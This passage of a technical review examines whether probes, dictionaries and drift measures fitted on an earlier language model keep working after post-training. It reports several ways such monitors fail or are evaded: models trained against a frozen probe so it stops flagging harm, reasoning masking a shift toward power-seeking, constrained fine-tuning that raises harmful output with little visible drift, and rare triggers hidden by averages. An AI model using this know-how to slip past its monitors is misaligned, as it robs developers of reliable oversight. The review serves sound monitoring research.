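The results show that the base model has no single refusal mechanism that every kind of training activates, but the mechanisms may still use only features the base model already has. Different heads and blocks can write to the same existing directions, and a refusal direction that looks new can be a mixture of old features. A base dictionary could describe such a mixture, although 64 base features captured only about a quarter of the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B.

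Some training methods force a model to find other ways to produce a behavior. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that repeatedly removes the refusal directions found so far and trains the model to refuse without them. Each round is meant to add a redundant refusal mechanism. A monitor that tracks only the original refusal direction could miss these mechanisms, whether or not they are built from features the base model already had.

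*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a very simple network, fine-tuning can add a feature that was absent from pretraining while leaving the existing features intact. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many features the network already has. The proof doesn't show how often fine-tuning adds new features to large language models.

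### What a small reconstruction error can hide

A base dictionary could reconstruct a later model's activations well and still miss an important new feature. Supporters of frozen dictionaries cite the good reconstruction, but the 2 to 3% loss that Galichin and colleagues measured is an average, and a new feature could matter while adding far less than that to the loss.

Suppose a base dictionary has a feature along the first axis but nothing along the second, and post-training adds a feature along (0.6, 0.8). At strength 5, this adds (3, 4) to the activation. The dictionary registers a rise of 3 in the old feature and leaves (0, 4) unexplained, which has a squared length of 16. If the whole activation has a squared length of about 2,500, the error on that token is

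16 / 2,500 = 0.64%

If the new feature is active on one token in a hundred, it adds only 0.0064 percentage points to the average error. But a later layer could weight the second axis heavily enough to change the model's answer.

The rise of 3 is also misleading because it appears under the old feature's label. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* assumes that any change in a frozen SAE's features reflects a real shift in the model, since the SAE has not changed. The activation has shifted in this example, but a developer would attribute the shift to the wrong concept.

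What a dictionary fails to reconstruct matters in practice, as the error of Minder and colleagues' crosscoder showed. Reconstruction error can also be a poor guide to a dictionary's usefulness. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for fine-tuned models had much lower error than SAEs for base models but were far worse at detecting machine-written text.

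A large remainder doesn't prove that post-training created new features either. Every SAE leaves something unexplained even on the model it was trained on, partly because it fails to learn some of that model's features.

### An experiment that could decide

A good test would start with a pretrained base and train a dictionary on it using plenty of conversations as well as ordinary text. The experimenter would then run the base and post-trained models on the same prompts and split the difference between their activations:

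h_post − h_base = part the base dictionary can express + remainder

Adding each part separately to the base activation, as Minder and colleagues did with their crosscoder, would show which part restores a behaviour such as refusal. If the expressible part restores it and the remainder has no more effect than a random vector of the same length, old features are enough for that behaviour. If the remainder restores it, the dictionary lacks something important.

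To find out whether the remainder contains new features or the dictionary was too small, the experimenter could train larger and larger dictionaries on the base model alone. Larger dictionaries should capture more of the rare features the base model already had, while features it lacked should stay in the remainder. The experimenter could also check, on as wide a range of text as possible, whether the base model's activations ever vary along the remainder's main directions.

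The method would also need a test with a known answer. One could adapt Jain and colleagues' story models by pretraining one small model with a certain concept and another without it, then fine-tuning both to use it. The concept should be hard to assemble from others, because otherwise the second model might learn to use it by combining features it already has. If the method can't tell these two models apart, its failure to find new features in a large model would be very weak evidence that there are none.

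## Do readouts fitted on the earlier model keep working?

Post-training can change how a model represents its existing features even if it adds no new ones, so a probe fitted on the reference model may give wrong readings on the later model. Some shifts in the activations preserve the probe's ranking of inputs but make its alarm threshold useless, while others damage the ranking too.

### How a probe goes stale

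Suppose a probe scores requests for harmfulness. In the reference model, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The separation d′ is the gap between the two averages divided by that standard deviation, so here it is 3. For scores like these,

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A separation of 3 gives an AUC of 0.983. The developer sets the alarm threshold at 2.33, which 1% of harmless requests and 75% of harmful ones exceed. The table shows how the frozen probe and threshold would perform after various changes to the model.

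| Change in the new model | AUC | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Every score rises by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% |
| The gap between the groups rotates by 30° | 0.967 | 1.0% | 61% |
| Random noise doubles the variance of the scores | 0.933 | 5.0% | 68% |
| Only the harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |

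Shifting every request's score by the same amount does not change the AUC, but it can multiply false alarms by nine or halve the number of harmful requests caught.

In the rotation, the average harmful activation moves from (3, 0) to (2.6, 1.5), while the average harmless one stays at (0, 0). The two are still 3 apart, but the probe reads only the first coordinate, so it registers a separation of

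3 × cos 30° ≈ 2.6

or 87% of the original. A rotation of 60 degrees would leave half, and one of 90 degrees would leave nothing, even though a probe refitted on the new model would separate the groups as well as ever.

This cosine rule assumes that only the averages rotate and the scatter around them stays the same. If the whole cloud of activations rotated into a dimension that the requests had not used before, the scatter along the probe's direction would shrink by 13% as well, and the AUC would not change. So the angle alone doesn't determine how much AUC a probe loses.

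The probe catches 37% of harmful requests in two of the rows, but the remedies differ. If every score has fallen by 1, lowering the threshold by 1 restores the original performance. If only the harmful scores have fallen, lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. In that case, the developer might refit the probe on new labelled activations. If the refitted probe works well, training moved the information; otherwise, training removed it or made it harder to read.

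### Small updates to chat models

Duan measured how often probes fail when a developer updates a finished chat model. Duan froze probes fitted on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and retested them after up to 12 kinds of update. Using six layers and five random subsamples of the training data brought the total to 2,520 tests. A fall in AUC of at least 0.05 counted as a large drop, and a probe with an AUC below 0.70 counted as unusable.

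Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, caused a large drop in only 1.9% of 840 tests and made no probe unusable. LoRA fine-tuning caused a large drop in 43% of tests, and in 54% when Duan quantised the model to 4 bits before training it. In both cases, about 14% of the probes became unusable.

The results also varied greatly with what the probe was looking for.

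| Property of the prompt | Median AUC before the update | Median change | Tests with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

The refusal-compliance probe separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Despite its name, it doesn't predict whether the model will refuse. The prompts come from XSTest, a public test set.

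These percentages include the quantisation tests, which make up a third of the total. For fine-tuning alone, Duan's counts imply that at least 82% of the personal-information tests showed a large drop, compared with at most 12% of the refusal-compliance tests.

Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property that the model encodes in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal information from text, so it acted directly on the property the probe detects. The AUC scale exaggerates the contrast somewhat. By the formula above, a 0.05 drop in AUC corresponds to a 19% loss of separation for a probe that starts at 0.848, but a 35% loss for one that starts at 0.993.

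The tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because Duan tested each LoRA add-on twice, once as a separate component and once merged into the model's weights, and nearly the same set of probes failed both times. But the difference between the quantisation and fine-tuning results is much too large to be explained by this double counting.

Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 cases checked. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the information but left it readable. That is encouraging for developers who can get new labels, but a developer with only the frozen probe would not know that it had failed.

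### From a pretrained base to a finished model

To track the whole of post-training, a readout has to keep working after a much bigger change to the model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained XSTest probes on four pretrained base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled through SFT on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger model R1.

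| Pretrained base | AUC on the base | Change on the distilled model (rotation) | Change on the chat model (rotation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 (35°) | −0.006 (34°) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | −0.011 (35°) | +0.017 (24°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 (31°) | +0.027 (17°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 (31°) | +0.006 (17°) |

The rotation of the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one didn't predict the change in AUC. Distillation rotated directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt began with "How", by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety.

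The cosine rule predicts that a frozen probe on the distilled models will keep 82% to 86% of the separation that a refitted probe would find. The frozen probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions the probe doesn't read. But the uncertainty for each model is 11 to 19 percentage points either way, so the excess over the prediction is only suggestive.

The stable AUC also understates how much staleness hurt the frozen probes, because the classes were easier to separate in the successors than in their bases. On the distilled Llama model, the frozen probe had an AUC of 0.897 and a refitted one 0.930. A developer who compared the frozen probe only with its original AUC of 0.908 would see a gap of 0.011 instead of 0.033.

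Tsatsos repeated the test on 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark which was not used to train the probes. The change in AUC was again small, between −0.015 and +0.053. But the probes were not very good even on the base models, where staleness can't be the cause. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful and caught 59% to 81% of the toxic ones. On the distilled models, the false alarm rate rose to between 38% and 68%, even though the AUC had hardly changed.

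The probes may partly be responding to alarming language. On OR-Bench, a simple classifier using only the text had an AUC of 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. A probe that mainly detects words in the prompt may well keep working after post-training, because post-training doesn't change those words. Its continued success would be much weaker evidence that a direction for honesty or power-seeking survives.

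Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied beliefs that chat models refuse to state, such as an occupation's average rate of substance abuse. They trained probes on pretrained Gemma 2 and Yi models to predict each model's answer from its activations on a neutral sentence naming the occupation. They then applied the probes to the instruction-tuned versions and used jailbreaks (prompts that get around a refusal) to find out what those models would have answered.

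For many questions, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model itself. It did worse on political figures and made-up names, although the chat model's own probe often did poorly there too. The results suggest that instruction tuning hides some beliefs without moving their representations. However, Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by correlation, which doesn't change if every prediction is too high by the same amount. They also reported results from the best layer for each probe. A developer who had to choose a layer and a threshold in advance could expect worse results.

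There is less evidence about RL. Tsatsos also tested the probes on checkpoints trained from the same bases by RL alone, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. But the checkpoints' activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, so this result is only weak evidence about RL in general.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found an RL run that did make a probe stale. Their prompts assign a one-word task to each of several items, add some distracting words and then ask for the task of one item. The probe predicts the right answer from the model's activations. As Olmo-3 7B trained on a coding reward, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A refitted probe reached 0.792. Refitting recovered only about half of the loss, far less than in Duan's tests, so RL had apparently also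 made the information harder for a linear probe to read. The task doesn't involve values, but the result shows that RL can't be assumed to be harmless to probes.

### Conflicting results on XSTest

Duan and Tsatsos report different results overall but agree on XSTest, where both found little damage to probes. Tsatsos trained probes only on XSTest, and they still worked after the training that turned a pretrained base into a finished model. A short LoRA run ruined many of Duan's probes, but the ones trained on XSTest were the most stable. Duan found the most damage on personal information, which Tsatsos did not test.

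The two studies also used different reference models and read them differently. Duan started from chat models, formatted the prompts as conversations, and read the last token at six fixed layers. Tsatsos started from pretrained base models, used plain text, averaged the last eight tokens, and picked the layer that best separated safe from unsafe prompts. Probes on a layer chosen this way may hold up better than probes on an average layer. Tsatsos also gave the chat models plain text, so we don't know whether the probes would keep working if the prompts changed to a conversation format too.

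XSTest probes are not always stable, so this doesn't fully reconcile the results. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos modelled a test on Duan's. They trained XSTest probes on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusing harmful requests. The frozen probes lost 0.08 to 0.10 AUC on the smaller model and 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger. Duan found a median loss of 0.005 on XSTest across all updates to two models, one of which was also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

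Part of the gap may come from how the two studies summarise their results. Bakker and Louizos report averages, which a few fragile layers can pull down without affecting the median. They found one such layer in the smaller model, where it accounted for most of the loss from quantisation. The choice of refusal examples could matter too. But Duan's updates also included safety training, so refusal-related training doesn't explain the difference by itself.

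These studies show only that fine-tuning often moves a probe's target, and that the name of the task doesn't reliably predict when. Du, Li and colleagues likewise found that the truthfulness direction survives post-training better than the refusal direction, but they used yet another set of models and methods. A developer therefore has to test each probe on each new checkpoint.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

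A probe can pass an AUC test and still be unfit for use. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold when the model changed. Across 18 such comparisons between public checkpoints, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18.

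| Update | False alarms, as a multiple of the earlier rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, pretrained to instruction-tuned | 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2 7B, pretrained to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2 7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

(The multiples are averages over many random splits of the prompts. For the first update, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.)

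The second row is the most worrying because the probe now misses half of what it used to detect, and missed detections are harder to notice than a sudden rise in false alarms.

The later stages of post-training damaged the readouts much less than the step from a pretrained model did. For OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, moving from SFT to DPO, or from DPO to the final model, changed the false-alarm rate by no more than about a fifth. The large jump for OLMo-2 at SFT is harder to interpret, because Shire and Kim also switched from plain text to the chat format at that stage. They describe a concurrent study that followed frozen probes through SFT, preference training and RL on OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and also found that most of the gap between the frozen and refitted probes was already present after SFT.

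Shire and Kim then asked whether a simple shift explains the failures. They adjusted each old score of a harmless prompt to match the new average μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁:

adjusted score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old values. The adjusted scores reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 comparisons, which included other layers of the same models. Adjusting only the average worked in 46. In most cases, then, the update had moved and stretched the scores without reordering them much.

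The developer can easily fix this by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. Shire and Kim found that this brought the false-alarm rate back to within about 4% of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. It needs no new labels, whereas recalibrating the trait-space monitor requires graded answers. But moving the threshold doesn't help the probe if it has become worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. After the first Mistral update, the probe with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update.

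None of these updates used the probe's score in training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that when a model is trained against a frozen probe, the probe can stop flagging harm that the model still produces.

### Mapping new activations onto old ones

When the ranking itself has suffered, a developer can try to undo the movement before applying the old probe. Duan's version, label-free realignment, runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and pairs the two activations for each prompt at one layer. It then fits a matrix A that turns each new activation into something close to its old partner. One way to do this is to choose

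A = the matrix that minimises the sum over prompts of ‖A h_new − h_ref‖²

The frozen probe scores the mapped activation A h_new instead of h_new. The map A aligns whole activations and uses no information about which prompts are harmful, so the same map can be used for every probe at a given layer.

Duan tested whether realignment repairs probes across 216 combinations of model, probe, update and layer. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. Recovering half of the lost AUC counted as a repair, which is a lenient threshold, but the actual recovery was close to complete. Realigned probes for personal information had an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so realignment depended on pairing each prompt with itself across the two models.

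Realignment was less successful at restoring thresholds. Shire and Kim tried it on 27 updates where the AUC had not fallen. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with a freely fitted map, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore reset its threshold as well. The concurrent study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 found that realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but sometimes made the probe worse than leaving it unchanged.

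A more basic problem with using realignment to measure drift is that it can remove the drift. In the earlier worked example, the mean activation moved from (2, 1) to (3, 1), and a trait score rose from 2.0 to 2.6. A map fitted on those prompts would send the new mean back to about (2, 1), and the score would return to about 2.0. A developer wants this from a monitor of incoming requests, because a request is just as harmful after the update as before. But someone who wants to know whether the model has become more power-seeking needs the rise in score as evidence.

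Fitting the map on one set of prompts and measuring drift on another would help a little. It would preserve changes specific to the second set, but any change common to both would still disappear.

### Angles to anchor examples

Another approach is to avoid the model's own coordinates altogether. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, proposed describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed list of examples, which they call anchors. With k anchors a₁ to aₖ, an input x becomes the list

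r(x) = (sim(h(x), h(a₁)), …, sim(h(x), h(aₖ)))

where sim is the cosine similarity. If a model rotates or uniformly rescales all its activations, the cosines stay the same. So these coordinates, like CKA, ignore rotation. Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on two separately trained sets of word vectors. Vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 in their original coordinates and 0.86 after conversion with 300 shared anchors.

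A shift does change the coordinates. For instance, an anchor at (1, 0) and an example at (0.8, 0.6) are 37 degrees apart. Rotating both by a quarter-turn preserves that angle, but adding (1, 0) to both moves them to (2, 0) and (1.8, 0.6), which are only 18 degrees apart. This is a weakness for tracking updates, since Shire and Kim found that shifts are a large part of what goes wrong.

Bakker and Louizos adapted the method to language models, replacing the cosine with the angle itself:

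angle = arccos(h(x) · h(a) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(a)‖))

The main version of the method joins the activations from all layers into one vector before measuring the angles. A probe trained on these angles can run on a model of any width or depth, as long as that model has processed the same anchors.

Anchored probes transferred surprisingly well between unrelated models, keeping on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUC of a probe trained on the target model. Ordinary probes moved between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B did no better than chance, even though the two models have activations of the same size. But the anchored probes sometimes failed completely. A transferred probe for whether a maths solution would be correct had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every probe transferred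 to Llama 3.2 3B performed close to chance, although a probe trained on that model worked. In both cases, the information was present in the target model but related differently to the anchors.

The fine-tuning test is more relevant to drift. The table shows how many AUC points the frozen XSTest probes lost after LoRA training on refusals.

| Reference model | Training examples | Ordinary probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers | Six layers, anchors recomputed |
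|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 256 | 9.7 | 6.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 512 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 256 | 8.1 | 13.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 512 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The six-layer probes were clearly the most robust, but insensitivity to rotation can't explain this. In the first three columns of results for anchored and ordinary probes, Bakker and Louizos kept everything from the old model fixed, including the anchors' activations, so rotating the new model's activations changes their angles to the anchors. In the example above, a quarter-turn takes (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), which is 127 degrees from the old anchor instead of 37.

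Recomputing the anchors with the new model, as in the last column, makes the anchored probes unaffected by rotation again. But it did not improve the six-layer probes, and sometimes made them much worse. The benefit of the six-layer probes may come mainly from combining layers, because a shift at one layer then affects the result less. On the larger model, one-layer anchored probes did worse than ordinary ones, which also suggests this. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together would show how much the anchors contribute.

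Like realignment, recomputed anchors hide any rotation common to all activations, so they are better suited to keeping a monitor running than to measuring what changed.

### What would settle the question

Nearly all tests on successive checkpoints use properties of the prompt. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so the experimenter can reuse the same labels after every update. But honesty and sycophancy are properties of the model's behaviour, so the experimenter has to grade each checkpoint's responses again to test a frozen readout. For example, testing an honesty readout means checking whether the old direction still separates the new checkpoint's honest answers from its dishonest ones.

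A good experiment would therefore use an open model with every training stage released, such as Tülu 3 or OLMo-3. The experimenter would fit probes on the pretrained base and again on the SFT checkpoint, for both values and properties of the prompt. Fitting each probe several times on different samples would show how much of any rotation is noise. The experimenter would test each frozen probe on every later checkpoint against a probe refitted there, and report the AUC and the false-alarm rate at the old threshold. Running each model on both plain text and conversations would separate the effect of format from that of training.

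If the frozen probes for values, with their thresholds reset, performed as well as the refitted ones, developers could use one set of readouts from the pretrained base to the finished assistant. If they performed worse, developers would have to refit the readouts during post-training and could no longer directly compare a score of 2.6 after RL with a score of 2.0 before it.

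## Does movement in activations mean that behaviour has changed?

A readout can work well on a later checkpoint and still mislead a developer, because it measures activations and the developer cares about behaviour. Activations can move while behaviour stays the same, and people learn to ignore a monitor that raises such false alarms. Behaviour can also change while the readout hardly moves, and a developer who misses the change may deploy the model.

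Both errors are possible even in very simple networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks that turn an input x into a hidden activation h and then into an output y:

h = W₁x

y = W₂h

Training can change h without changing any output if it replaces W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ for an invertible matrix Q, as in the earlier quarter-turn example. A monitor that tracks h would then raise a false alarm. If training changes only W₂, the outputs change but h doesn't, so the monitor would miss it. Braun and colleagues also found that networks that tolerate small random changes to their weights have to use representations that reflect their task, which limits how h can change while the outputs stay the same.

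*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) similarly proves that two models' output probabilities can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map relates their representations. Neither proof shows how often such cases arise in post-training, so we need experiments that measure both activations and behaviour.

### Seven concepts in four models

Elcock and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. Their reference models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Besides the SFT and RL runs on maths and programming described earlier, they tried SFT with a KL penalty. They assessed 15 aspects of alignment, covering safety, factuality, stability of opinions, social harm, controllability and instruction-following.

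The average absolute shift in behaviour was 4.96 percentage points after SFT and 1.53 after RL. Some of this gap may come from the learning rate, which was two to four times as high for SFT. In the two models with reported results for the KL penalty, the average shift across individual tests fell from 4.68 points without a penalty to 2.29 with the strongest one. The penalty pulled both improvements and declines back toward the reference.

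For seven of the behaviours, the researchers also measured how far apart a model keeps examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't. They averaged the activations of each set at the last input token, at the layer that separated the sets best, and computed

separation ratio = ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ in the later model / ‖μ_pos − μ_neg‖ in the reference model

A ratio below 1 means the two averages have moved closer together. SFT brought them closer for refusal and power-seeking but barely changed their separation for stereotypes and coordination with other AI systems. RL mostly left the separation unchanged. Across checkpoints, the change in separation correlated with the change in behaviour for every concept.

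| Concept | Correlation with behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
| Coordination | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

These correlations are high, but they don't show that a frozen readout tracks behaviour, because the formula recomputes the averages for each checkpoint, which amounts to refitting the direction every time. In the earlier example where the gap between harmless and harmful requests rotated by 30 degrees, the frozen probe registered only 87% of the original separation, whereas the separation ratio would have been exactly 1.

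The relationship between separation and behaviour also changes sign between concepts. A fall in separation goes with a lower behavioural score for refusal but a higher one for power-seeking, so a developer who sees a ratio of 0.9 can't interpret it without already knowing the sign for that concept. Of the two explanations Elcock and colleagues suggest, the more plausible is that some behavioural scores run in the opposite direction. The other, that some directions encode the absence of a behaviour, can't be right for this measure, because the distance between two averages is the same whichever set counts as positive.

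The intervals are probably too narrow. They were calculated as if each checkpoint were an independent observation, but all the checkpoints come from four models, and checkpoints from one run are especially similar because each continues from the last. Each combination of model, method and dataset had only one random seed. Pooling SFT with RL could also inflate the correlations. If SFT changes both measures and RL changes neither, the two will correlate even if separation can't be used to distinguish a harmful SFT run from a harmless one.

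For six of the seven concepts, the behavioural score also comes from the probabilities the model gives to prepared answers. Those probabilities may follow the activations more closely than free-form behaviour would.

An alarm based on displacement would also have misled a developer in this study, because displacement kept growing during SFT even while sycophancy partly recovered. Other behaviours kept getting worse. For example, instruction-following in the Qwen2.5 model trained on maths fell from 7.4 points below the reference at the first checkpoint tested to 11.8 points below at the last.

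### Similar movement, different damage

In *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, Tonmoy (2026) tried to hold the amount of geometric change constant while varying what the model learned. The reference model was E5-base-v2, which turns texts into vectors so that a search engine can find the passages closest to a query. Tonmoy fine-tuned it with LoRA in two ways on passages from the search dataset MS MARCO. Contrastive training taught it to place queries near matching passages, much as its pretraining had, while masked-word training taught it to fill in hidden words.

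Tonmoy measured the change using CKA and the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that stayed the same. The last two columns show the change in retrieval quality, in points out of 100, on MS MARCO and on NFCorpus, a medical search test.

| Change to the model | Neighbours kept | CKA | MS MARCO | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, LoRA | 60% | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Contrastive, all weights | 57% | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
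| Random noise added to weights | 57% | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Masked-word, LoRA | 43% | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

The abstract overstates how similar the geometric drift was in the two fine-tunes by calling it fixed. The harmful fine-tune replaced 57% of neighbours and the nearly harmless one 40%. Still, the damage on MS MARCO differed much more than the drift did, by a factor of about five compared with 1.4.

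Full contrastive fine-tuning and random noise are a closer match, since both kept 57% of neighbours. The noise did about four times as much damage as the fine-tuning on NFCorpus, but only half as much on MS MARCO, so which one did more damage depended on the behaviour tested.

Tonmoy also fine-tuned BERT, an older model pretrained to predict masked words. Contrastive training replaced 68% of its neighbours and improved its NFCorpus score by 16 points, while masked-word training replaced 16% and improved the score by about one point. Tonmoy treats this as a second failure of geometric measures. I would put it more mildly, since the score did change more in the model that moved more, but a distance can't show whether that change was an improvement.

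In other experiments, geometric measures tracked behaviour more closely. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a model that matches images with text. Across runs with different training methods, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.952 with how much old accuracy the models kept. The correlation was still 0.938 when CKA was measured after only the first pass through the training data. Raju added increasing noise to 26 embedding models and found rank correlations of about 0.93 between geometric drift and lost accuracy. The noise result is weaker evidence, because more noise increases both.

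Tonmoy accepts that geometric measures can track damage when the kind of training stays the same. A developer who repeats one recipe might therefore calibrate a useful threshold, but shouldn't expect it to work for a new recipe.

A retrieval model's behaviour depends directly on distances between its output vectors, with no later layers to reinterpret them, so geometry should predict behaviour better there than in a chatbot. A simple distance measure failed even in this favourable case, which is a good reason to distrust it elsewhere. But worse search results are a loss of ability, not a change in values, so the experiment can't show how often the measure would miss a change in honesty or power-seeking. The matched safe and dangerous runs of Nghiem and colleagues are better evidence on that point.

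### When a false alarm is a hidden change

A false alarm is hard to prove, because the behavioural test may have been too weak to detect a change. The best example is in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. The reference was a copy trained only on correct answers to the same questions.

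Kaplan then used the trait directions of Nghiem and colleagues to read each model's activations. Kaplan measured behaviour by asking each model 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. The table shows the power-seeking reading as a share of its full shift, and the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

| Harmful share of training data | Power-seeking reading | Behaviour, reasoning on | Behaviour, reasoning off |
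|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | 49% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | 71% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | 94% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

The 75% model's activations had moved most of the way, but with reasoning on, its answers were within about three points of the reference model's. The same weights gave 30 points fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. The movement in activations therefore reflected a real change, though it would have looked like a false alarm if the model had been tested only with reasoning on. In another run, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change.

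Kaplan also found what looks like a false alarm. Training on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading without making the model's answers more self-interested. This shift was about twice as large as the further shift that harmful content added. A developer who compared only the original model with the one trained on harmful content would have attributed the whole shift to power-seeking, though most of it came from ordinary fine-tuning.

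Even this model had changed in another way, though. With reasoning off, its refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original's. "False alarm" is therefore accurate for the trait named on the readout, but not for the model's behaviour as a whole.

The readings were also noisy. On some traits, two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. Changing the sample of test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%, so a developer who estimates uncertainty from the prompts alone will mistake some seed noise for drift.

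A coarse behavioural test can miss a change in behaviour, which makes the movement in activations look like a false alarm. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) reports that the representations of three pretrained models reorganised substantially during fine-tuning while their refusal rates stayed at 2% to 3%. A more sensitive comparison of next-token probabilities showed that their outputs had changed too.

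Some movement appears to be harmless. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through pretraining. For 16 Python constructs whose grammar fixes the next token, the model's loss reached its floor within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons that mattered for each construct kept changing until the end. At that point, removing the neurons that had mattered early on did no more measurable harm than removing random ones. The model was pretrained on two trillion tokens, so the much shorter post-training stages may cause less turnover.

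### How behaviour changes without visible movement

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a safety-tuned model on harmful examples while limiting how far its activations could move from those of a frozen copy. Between two checkpoints, the share of harmful responses rose from 12% to 59%, but the distance from the copy stayed at about 35. Harmless training without the limit moved the activations further from the copy's. The experiment shows that measuring distance can fail to detect a change in behaviour, but because it deliberately kept the distance small, it doesn't show that such failures are common in ordinary post-training.

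Averages can also hide a change that affects only a few inputs. Suppose a model's activations shift by 10 units when a prompt contains a certain trigger, and one prompt in 1,000 contains it. The average activation moves by only 0.01 units. If none of the monitor's prompts contain the trigger, the measured average doesn't move.

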